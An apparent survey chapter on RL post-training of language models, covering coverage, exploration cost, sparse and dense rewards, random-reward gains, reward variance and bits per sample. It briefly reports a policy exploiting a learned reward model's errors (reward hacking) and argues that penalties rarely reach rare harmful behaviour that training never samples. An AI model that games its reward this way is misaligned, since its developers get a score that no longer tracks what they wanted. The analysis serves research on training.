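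The loss is an even worse guide to coverage for long responses, because errors add up over tokens. A gap of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The general bound on coverage failure is $\text{Cov}_N \le \text{KL}/\log(N/e)$, where KL is the divergence over whole responses. With a divergence of 10 nats, guaranteeing a coverage failure of at most 10% would take about $10^{44}$ samples. The bound is correct but not useful here, since actual coverage may be far better than it guarantees.

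Rare events can even make the divergence infinite. Suppose one response in a thousand is of an unusual type and the training data contain 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the type never appears in the data. If it doesn't, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, and the divergence is infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of responses.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task with checkable answers. The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes worsened, and for large $N$ coverage predicted pass@N better than the divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

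Even so, next-token training tends to produce good coverage. Giving a training example a probability $N$ times too low reduces the log-likelihood by about $\log N$, so a model that maximises likelihood can do this to only a few examples. The resulting guarantee avoids the direct dependence on response length that weakens the bound above. It assumes that the class of models includes the true distribution and that training finds the likelihood's maximum. The training text must also contain good responses to the task for the model to cover them.

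### The cost in feedback and the cost in computation

Foster and colleagues distinguish between the feedback and the computation that exploration requires. They measure feedback by the number of responses that a person or an automatic checker has to score, and computation by the number of responses the model has to generate. An algorithm could generate a thousand responses and request scores for only two.

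Their main theorems concern a simplified policy, the linear softmax:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle / \beta\big)$$

The features $\phi(x,y)$ are a fixed list of $d$ numbers that describe a response, and training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. This is roughly like freezing all of a language model except its last layer. Foster and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights gives the optimal policy exactly, that the weights and features are bounded, and that an algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling it. The difference in reward between two responses to a prompt is then a linear function of their features, so the rewards of some responses help predict those of others.

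The first result concerns passive sampling, the ordinary kind of exploration that PPO uses. For online DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that keeps sampling fresh pairs of responses, earlier work by Xie and colleagues had shown that the amount of feedback can be as large as

$$T_{\text{data}} \gtrsim \min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

The $\gtrsim$ sign means the bound holds up to constant factors. If the starting model needs a million attempts to find a good response, the algorithm may need about a million scores, nearly all of them for bad responses.

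Deliberate exploration removes this need for feedback. Xie and colleagues' algorithm XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training objective. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal objective using on the order of $d^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ scores, regardless of coverage. This is possible because there are only $d$ weights to learn, however many responses exist. But the bonus makes the objective hard to optimise, and no efficient way to do so was known.

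Foster and colleagues then prove that poor coverage still increases the computation required. Their construction has one prompt and a single hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm can search through settings of $\theta$ until one makes the hidden response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. Or it can sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts. No algorithm in their framework does substantially better than the faster of these two methods, unless it obtains scores for a constant fraction of all possible responses. The framework excludes one obvious remedy, having a person write the response and add it to the fine-tuning data.

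Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves low feedback and pays for coverage only in computation. It has two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model. It requests scores for a pair only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly. There are only so many directions in $d$ dimensions, so the number of requests stays limited however many pairs it draws.
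2. It fits a reward model to the scores and samples responses that this model rates highly, ignoring predictions in directions with too little data. To do so, it draws from the starting model and keeps highly rated responses more often than others, at a cost of about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws for each one it keeps. It scores these responses and refits the reward model.

The final policy uses the same procedure, so generating each response after training also takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. A hundred draws might be acceptable for an important question, but a million would not be.

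A better training objective can't remove this limit in general. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm which explores only by sampling from linear softmax policies, as XPO does, can't be efficient in both feedback and computation, even when coverage is good. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. The result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because its selection step produces distributions that no linear softmax policy can represent.

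All these results treat a response as one action. Token-level coverage compares the optimal policy with the starting model one token at a time:

$$C_{\text{cond}} = \max_{s,\,v} \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is a prompt with the response so far, and $v$ is a possible next token. In the earlier example of ten choices with a 2% probability each, if the optimal policy makes all ten nearly certain, the response-level ratio is about $50^{10}$, or $10^{17}$, while the token-level ratio is 50. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation grows polynomially with the token-level ratio. It works backwards from the last token, and at each position it collects partial responses that help identify which next tokens lead to high reward.

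This improvement also requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which linear rewards don't guarantee. For that to hold, the value of a half-finished response must be linear in the features, apart from a shift that doesn't depend on the next token, so the features must contain a lot of information. In a problem that gives a reward only when all ten choices are right, such features would already separate promising beginnings from hopeless ones. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

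The theorems apply to scores from a checker or a human labeller, and the main algorithms extend to comparisons between two responses. The algorithms may not work for real language models, where training changes the features as well as the weights. The lower bounds describe worst cases, so a particular task may be easier if partly correct responses give useful information about better ones.

### Making one sentence more or less likely

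Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it directly. They chose a target sentence, the *Forrest Gump* line comparing life to a box of chocolates, and prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models. They left the first version unmodified. To raise coverage in the second, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 20% the target and 80% other film quotations. To lower coverage in the third, they trained the model to make the target unlikely. Reinforcement learning then rewarded responses that contained the exact sentence, with a deduction for extra text. This reward is verifiable, and it is sparse because a near miss earns nothing.

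The table shows how often each model produced the target in 10,000 samples. The last column comes from separate runs with a dense reward, which gives partial credit for similarity to the target.

| Model | Raised version, before → after sparse reward | Unmodified, before → after sparse reward | Unmodified, after dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | Over 98% |
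| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.0% |

The lowered versions started at 0.00% and stayed there. The best evidence that coverage mattered comes from comparing versions of the same model, because the raised and unmodified versions differ only in the fine-tuning. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have better coverage. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the sentence, while the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B produced it about 31 times in 10,000.

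Clay and colleagues' table shows that Qwen3-1.7B's success rate with the sparse reward rose from 0.48% to 10.0%, about twentyfold, which contradicts their statement that it "failed entirely". The model did not learn the sentence reliably in the training it had, but a longer run might have improved it further.

A simple calculation suggests why such a model can look stuck. Treat every response as a success or a failure, and let one parameter $z$ set the success probability, $p = \sigma(z)$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so gradient ascent raises $p$ at a rate proportional to

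$$p^2(1-p)^2$$

This rate is about fifty times as high at 3.52% as at 0.48%. It also increases as $p$ rises, which gives a long plateau followed by a rapid climb. The reward for the unmodified Qwen2-7B followed that pattern, staying low for about 40 steps and then rising quickly. A real model has many parameters, and the algorithm may rescale the rewards, so the factor of fifty is only illustrative.

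### A mathematics problem and partial credit

The second task was one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues prepared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested each with 128 samples.

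| Version | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Lowered | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the sparse reward, the unmodified model started at about the same rate as Qwen2-7B on the film quotation but reached only 10.2% instead of 99.9%. So there is no universal threshold between 0.5% and 3.5% above which training succeeds. The models and tasks differ, and the 3.92% comes from only about five correct answers.

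The dense reward made the difference here. A 32-billion-parameter model graded each solution and gave credit for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to removing the double-counted pair. Later milestones earned at least as much as earlier ones, and all five together earned 0.6. The correct answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Responses lost credit for repeating themselves without making progress or for leaving out the final answer box. Partial credit let the algorithm distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones, and reinforcing the better ones made complete solutions more common.

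Clay and colleagues' results support the claim that partial credit can make a rare behaviour common when a sparse reward doesn't. The paper concludes more broadly that dense rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, meaning almost no initial probability. However, its successes began from rates of 0.48% and 3.92%, which are low but not vanishing. Wherever the starting rate was 0.00%, the dense reward failed too. On the film quotation, it raised Qwen2-1.5B's rate only from 0.31% to 7.0%.

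Partial credit can raise a model's score without leading it to the correct answer. Under the dense reward, the lowered model's average score rose to about 0.6, the most that a wrong answer can earn, yet it never answered correctly. It apparently relearned most of the solution but not the answer that the earlier training had suppressed. Dense rewards can also weaken the incentive to match a target exactly. The raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact film quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a close imitation already scored well.

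The AIME experiment is also unusually favourable. The researchers knew the solution, designed the milestones for that one problem, and tested the model on the same problem. Some successful solutions combined steps differently from the solution used for fine-tuning, so the model had done more than copy it, but this does not show whether it got better at other problems.

### Gains from random rewards

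If training mostly strengthens what a model already does, even a meaningless reward might sometimes improve its scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, but gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

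The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with such rewards. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards made this already useful strategy more frequent, raising the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing each response to begin by announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

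It is less clear why random rewards should favour that strategy, since GRPO's advantages then average zero and the upward and downward updates should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens behaviour that is already common. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs sometimes improved or worsened by chance.

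Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that clipping provides too little signal to improve performance directly, though it does make the policy less random. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model. They cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation in a February 2026 version of their paper and say that the gains don't reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

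Another possible explanation is memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen models had seen test problems during pretraining, so random rewards may have made remembered answers more likely. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The difference could also arise because a strategy that works on familiar kinds of problem fails on harder new ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation mechanism inside the model, but it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would also include questions the model had really learned to solve.

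Clay and colleagues tested whether the choice of training prompts explains the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gains. Training on the chatbot prompts produced little improvement on one mathematics test, lowered the score on another, and made the policy much more random. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Subject seems the more likely explanation, because Shao and colleagues got their gains without restricting training to 100 problems.

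In the same test on OLMo 3, by contrast, random rewards on a broad set of prompts eventually destroyed performance in every area that Clay and colleagues measured. Models that had been through more fine-tuning kept their performance for longer. With random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model's policy became slightly less random, but its accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only about two or three points.

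Clay and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that narrow training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helped Qwen and harmed OLMo. That doesn't fit well with OLMo's starting accuracy of 86%, since strengthening mostly correct behaviour should have preserved that accuracy. The choice of prompts seems to determine how widely random rewards affect a model, but it doesn't fully predict whether they help or harm it.

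### Bad behaviour that training rarely sees

The arithmetic of rare successes also applies to rare failures. A penalty can reduce a bad behaviour only if the behaviour appears in the sampled responses. Suppose a model does something harmful in one response out of 100,000, and is trained on one sampled response to each of 31,000 prompts, the number in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. There is a 73% chance that the behaviour never appears during training. If the model then answers ten million questions from the public, the behaviour will appear about 100 times. A more severe penalty doesn't help if no sampled response triggers it.

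Penalties also become less effective as the behaviour they target becomes rarer. In the one-parameter calculation, a bad behaviour with a small probability $q$ declines at a rate proportional to $q^2$. Halving that probability therefore takes time proportional to $1/q$, so going from 0.01% to 0.005% takes 100 times as long as going from 1% to 0.5%. The objective would favour a much larger reduction, but the samples don't provide enough information to reach it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes a response about 22,000 times rarer relative to alternatives whose reward is one point higher.

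This simple calculation leaves out some advantages that language models have. They share parameters across situations, so penalising a common form of bad behaviour may reduce a rare form as well. A behaviour that is rare overall may also be common for certain prompts, which developers can include in training if they know them. Developers can also train on examples directly, but only for behaviour that somebody has already thought of. Clay and colleagues did this with their lowered models, pushing the probability of the target sentence below one in 10,000 without having to sample it first.

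### Why style is usually easier

Coverage is less often an obstacle for changes in style, such as a clearer explanation or a friendlier tone, because many different responses can satisfy the preference and a good starting model already writes some of them. If one response in twenty has the right tone, a batch of a few dozen will probably contain an example. By contrast, a model that must get ten separate steps of a proof right, with a 20% chance at each, will succeed about once in ten million attempts.

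A reward model's graded scores can also reward small improvements in style, whereas a check on the final answer usually gives no reward to a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake. These are reasons to expect a difference, but the experiments with verifiable rewards don't measure it.

Preference training can still be limited by poor coverage. Zheng and colleagues tried to run PPO without supervised fine-tuning and failed, possibly because the model rarely behaved like an assistant to begin with. People may also prefer an answer that contains an original idea or a fact the model doesn't know, neither of which it can supply by adopting a friendlier tone. Even if the model produces such an answer, the reward model may not score it highly, because it was trained on comparisons between responses that earlier models could write.

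## How much a single reward teaches

### Learning from differences

Coverage determines whether good responses turn up among the samples. How much the policy learns from them also depends on what its other samples earn. To see why, take one prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$, and draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy. Leaving out the KL penalty, the REINFORCE gradient equals

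$$\nabla V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them pair one response's reward with the other's gradient, and these average to zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The other two each supply half of the ordinary gradient. A pair of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing, however high or low those rewards are.

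For a binary reward with success probability $p$, two responses earn different rewards with probability $2p(1-p)$. The variance of the reward is half that, $p(1-p)$, because variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. GRPO compares a group of $G$ responses, whose rewards are all identical with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success probability $p$ | Reward variance | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
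|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

At $p = 0.01$, groups of 64 would still have identical rewards 53% of the time, despite using eight times as many responses. Although the table is symmetrical, the policy has little left to learn from prompts it nearly always gets right. It has a lot to learn from prompts it nearly always gets wrong, but the rewards give it almost no way to do so. A policy that has lost entropy can also get identical rewards because it writes much the same response every time.

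Such groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. In that run, 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced a group of eight with identical rewards, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The formula suggests one reason for the rise, since a prompt whose success rate goes from 50% to 95% starts producing uniformly correct groups.

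A group with identical rewards can change the policy only through the KL penalty, if there is one, as *ExTra* (2026) shows in a short proof. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. DAPO discards identical-reward groups, but only after generating them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty first and generating responses only for prompts of intermediate difficulty.

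Identical rewards don't explain every failure to learn a hard problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts gave GRPO a usable update, again using groups of eight and verifiable rewards. Slow-learning prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. Each of the 156 slow prompts produced a usable update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them produced at least as many as the average learnable prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also multiplied their updates by a factor about 17% larger than for easy prompts. A usable update may still not help the model learn, for instance when the only correct answer in the group came from faulty reasoning.

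### When the exact gradient vanishes

One might hope to solve the problem with more samples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this has limits, because the exact gradient is itself small when rewards hardly vary. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $L$ tokens, they show that

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{SD}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

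SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the scores that the model turns into token probabilities. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

A bound of this kind follows from the REINFORCE formula. With the expected reward $V$ as the baseline, the gradient is the average of $(r - V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$. The average size of the first factor is at most the reward's standard deviation. The second factor has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\gamma$, because the softmax function that converts the model's scores to probabilities limits each token's contribution to $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$. Multiplying these two limits gives a bound proportional to the standard deviation itself, which is slightly tighter than the published bound.

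The expected reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the policy is still far from optimal. PPO has the same problem at the start of each iteration. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix it because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can have a large gradient even when the right answer is unlikely. In the previous section's one-parameter model, the gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$, but the gradient of $\log p$, which SFT increases, is $1-p$. At $p = 0.001$, the first is about 0.001 and the second is 0.999. In a simplified setting with linear models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time reinforcement learning needs to make the right answer the most likely one grows at least as fast as $1/\text{SD}^2$, whereas for SFT it grows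 only with $\ln(1/\text{SD})$.

They then looked for vanishing gradients in GRUE, Ramamurthy and colleagues' benchmark of text-generation tasks. They used PPO to train two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards came from automatic text metrics or learned scorers such as a sentiment classifier, and none were learned from human feedback. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward under the pretrained model. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, the pretrained model often just continued the input text, so nearly all its outputs were equally bad.

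PPO changed the rewards of low-variation prompts less than those of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO also did worst relative to SFT on the datasets with more of these low-variation prompts.

These correlations could also arise because PPO never sampled the better responses. Razin and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. Then only one label earned +1 and the rest −1, and for some examples the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned. On these examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even without sampling error, while SFT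 quickly reached the maximum. The result held for networks classifying handwritten digits, small photographs and pairs of sentences. It also held when the examples started with a fairly high expected reward, which points to the lack of variation in reward as the cause.

On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101. The usual remedies of raising the learning rate, the temperature or an entropy bonus lowered that reward, but running SFT first raised it to 0.537. After SFT with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. This shorter SFT also sharply reduced the number of prompts with almost no variation in reward. It may therefore help mainly by getting the model to attempt the task, so that some attempts are better than others.

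That fits the failures described earlier, in which reinforcement learning was applied to weak base models. But the models in these experiments were small by current standards, and a modern base model that already attempts most tasks may need less help.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Rewards can lack variation because better responses are too rare, which is a problem of coverage, or because the reward barely distinguishes between the responses that the policy writes. The second reason matters especially for RLHF, where a reward model's graded scores nearly always differ, but the differences may be tiny or wrong.

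GRPO can hide how small the differences between rewards are, because it divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.706, 0.703, 0.697 and 0.694 give exactly the same advantages as the 1.3, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 in the first section's example. If differences of a few thousandths are noise, GRPO still updates the policy towards that noise at full strength.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examined what this means for choosing a reward model. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

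$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting model}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. The result applies to both the reward used for training and the "ground truth" reward it stands in for.

Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the starting model is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero. Another reward model might score one good response far above the rest but rank the remaining responses almost entirely wrongly. The policy would still learn to write that good response, in a time at most proportional to one over its starting probability. The best reward model also depends on the starting model. If two reward models each favor a different good response, the more useful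 one is whichever favors a response the policy already writes. These comparisons assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another.

In the experiments, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, to use as the starting model. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which came from the starting model, and pairs from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They built a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy against each one with RLOO.

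| Reward used for training | Variance under the starting model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
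| ArmoRM with gaps shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with shrunken gaps raised the ground truth reward, ArmoRM, much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. With longer training, this advantage disappeared because the policy exploited the learned model's errors, and the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

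After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in ground truth reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to have low variance, so they illustrate the theorem but are weak evidence of how strong the effect usually is.

The table also shows how noisy the scores are. The learned reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own responses, which it has to score during training.

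In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models against four public reward models. The reward model that produced the best policy depended on the starting model. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every starting model. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the ground truth reward, because high variance speeds up learning even when the reward model is inaccurate.

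That makes it risky to increase variance artificially. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) stretches the rewards within a group as far as possible while preserving their order and average. If four equally likely responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the stretched rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.025 to 0.25. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But the stretching also widens the gap between the second and third responses from 0.2 to 1, even if the reward model ranked them in that order by chance. If GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, that cancels the larger scale. The advantages then change only from 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so any benefit must come from weighting the responses differently.

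### Counting bits

Variance determines how strongly a reward can push the policy. A separate argument concerns how much information the reward contains. Three versions of it appeared in Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* and *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines, an AI company. Put together, their argument has five steps:

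1. In a policy-gradient update, the reward enters only through the advantage, a single number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$. The policy and the sampled text fix the direction before the reward arrives.
2. Processing a message can't add information to it. The update therefore contains no more information about what the reward favours than the advantage does.
3. A binary reward carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. The limit is the binary entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$ and 0.011 bits at $p = 0.001$.
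4. Next-token prediction reveals the correct answer at every token. Ord estimates that this is worth up to 16 bits per token at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it.
5. Processing a token costs roughly the same in both kinds of training, so reinforcement learning supplies far less information for the same computation.

By Ord's figures, a 10,000-token reasoning response provides at most one bit of information through the reward, while next-token prediction on the same amount of text provides about 30,000 bits. For tasks that take a million tokens, he puts the gap at around a factor of a million. For a 300-token chat response, the gap would be a factor of about 900.

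Patel concentrates on the third step. If a model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, being told the answer supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, while being told whether a guess was right supplies $H(p)$ bits on average. At $p = 0.001$, that is 10 bits against 0.011. On his graph, reinforcement learning overtakes supervised learning above $p = 0.5$, but this is because the graph compares an average with a single case. When both are averaged, the full answer always supplies at least as much information. For example, if a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, learning which one is right supplies 0.57 bits on average, and learning only whether the first is right supplies 0.47.

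If training on rewards supplies little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this prediction with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The researchers trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each and a verifiable reward. At one bit per response, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest add-on, at rank 1, had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the entire model. But in supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank add-ons fell behind full training as they ran out of capacity. The results match the prediction but don't prove the explanation, since the useful change to the model might be simple for some other reason.

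The first step limits the argument to policy gradients. Thinking Machines note that an algorithm that also learned to predict what it observes could learn more from each attempt. The third step assumes a binary reward, but a graded score could in principle carry more information. Ord observes that a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

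Preference training is also limited by the reward model, which can't contain more information about the labellers' preferences than their comparisons and its own pretraining supplied. A ranking of nine responses is one of 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits. The 33,000 rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model therefore contained at most about 610,000 bits, and using that model to score more responses didn't add to that.

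All of these numbers are upper limits, and the fourth step counts bits regardless of their value. Much of the surprise in text is useless. Patel gives the example of a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is", where no amount of skill could predict the next word. Both he and Ord accept that a reward may supply fewer but more valuable bits.

### When a few bits are enough

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, based a reply on this last point in July 2026. He accepts the count but notes that reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes visibly within ten. He suggests that this is because every bit of the reward concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from next-token prediction is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise. A few relevant bits can then be enough if the starting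 model needs only a small change to reach the desired behaviour, but they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch. Millidge calls the account speculative and offers no measurements for it.

Choosing the best of sixteen strategies that a model already uses takes only four bits. Shao and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, already favoured Python, so strengthening that preference was a very small change by this measure. Turning a one-in-a-million response into a likely one takes about 20 bits, but at that success rate each attempt supplies only about 0.00002 bits, so collecting 20 bits takes about a million attempts. This agrees with the waiting times in the earlier sections. Pretraining makes rewards useful by reducing the bits still needed and increasing the bits each response supplies.

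The part about noise is less well supported. Millidge's main evidence is that supervised training on a model's own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it has a target at every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information about the task is which responses passed the check, and reinforcement learning uses that same bit. For a single prompt, the first step of such training has the same average direction as REINFORCE with a binary reward and no baseline. The weaker results of supervised training could come from ignoring the failures or from the missing baseline, so irrelevant bits aren't needed to explain them.

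The reward also contains noise. A policy-gradient update applies the one bit to every token in the response, including those that had no effect on the outcome. The bit itself is often wrong when the reward model misranks a third or more of pairs drawn from the policy's own responses.

Even a change to a model that takes little space to store can be hard to find from rewards alone. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) wanted trained models that it could compress to a few kilobytes. It reports that reinforcement learning with so few adjustable parameters often gave poor results because the reward was sparse. It therefore trained a model without that restriction first, then trained one with few adjustable parameters to imitate it token by token.

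## One reward for a whole response: when equal credit for every token works

### Which token earned the reward

Suppose a language model has to name the capital of Australia in one sentence, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for the right city and 0 for any other. The model names Canberra in 30% of its responses and Sydney in the rest. One sampled response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which gets a reward of 1. Exploration has succeeded because the batch contains a correct response. The remaining problem is credit assignment, because only the word "Canberra" determined the reward, but the check returns one number for the whole sentence.

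The two problems can occur separately. If the model never named Canberra, no method of dividing credit would help, because there would be no success to credit.

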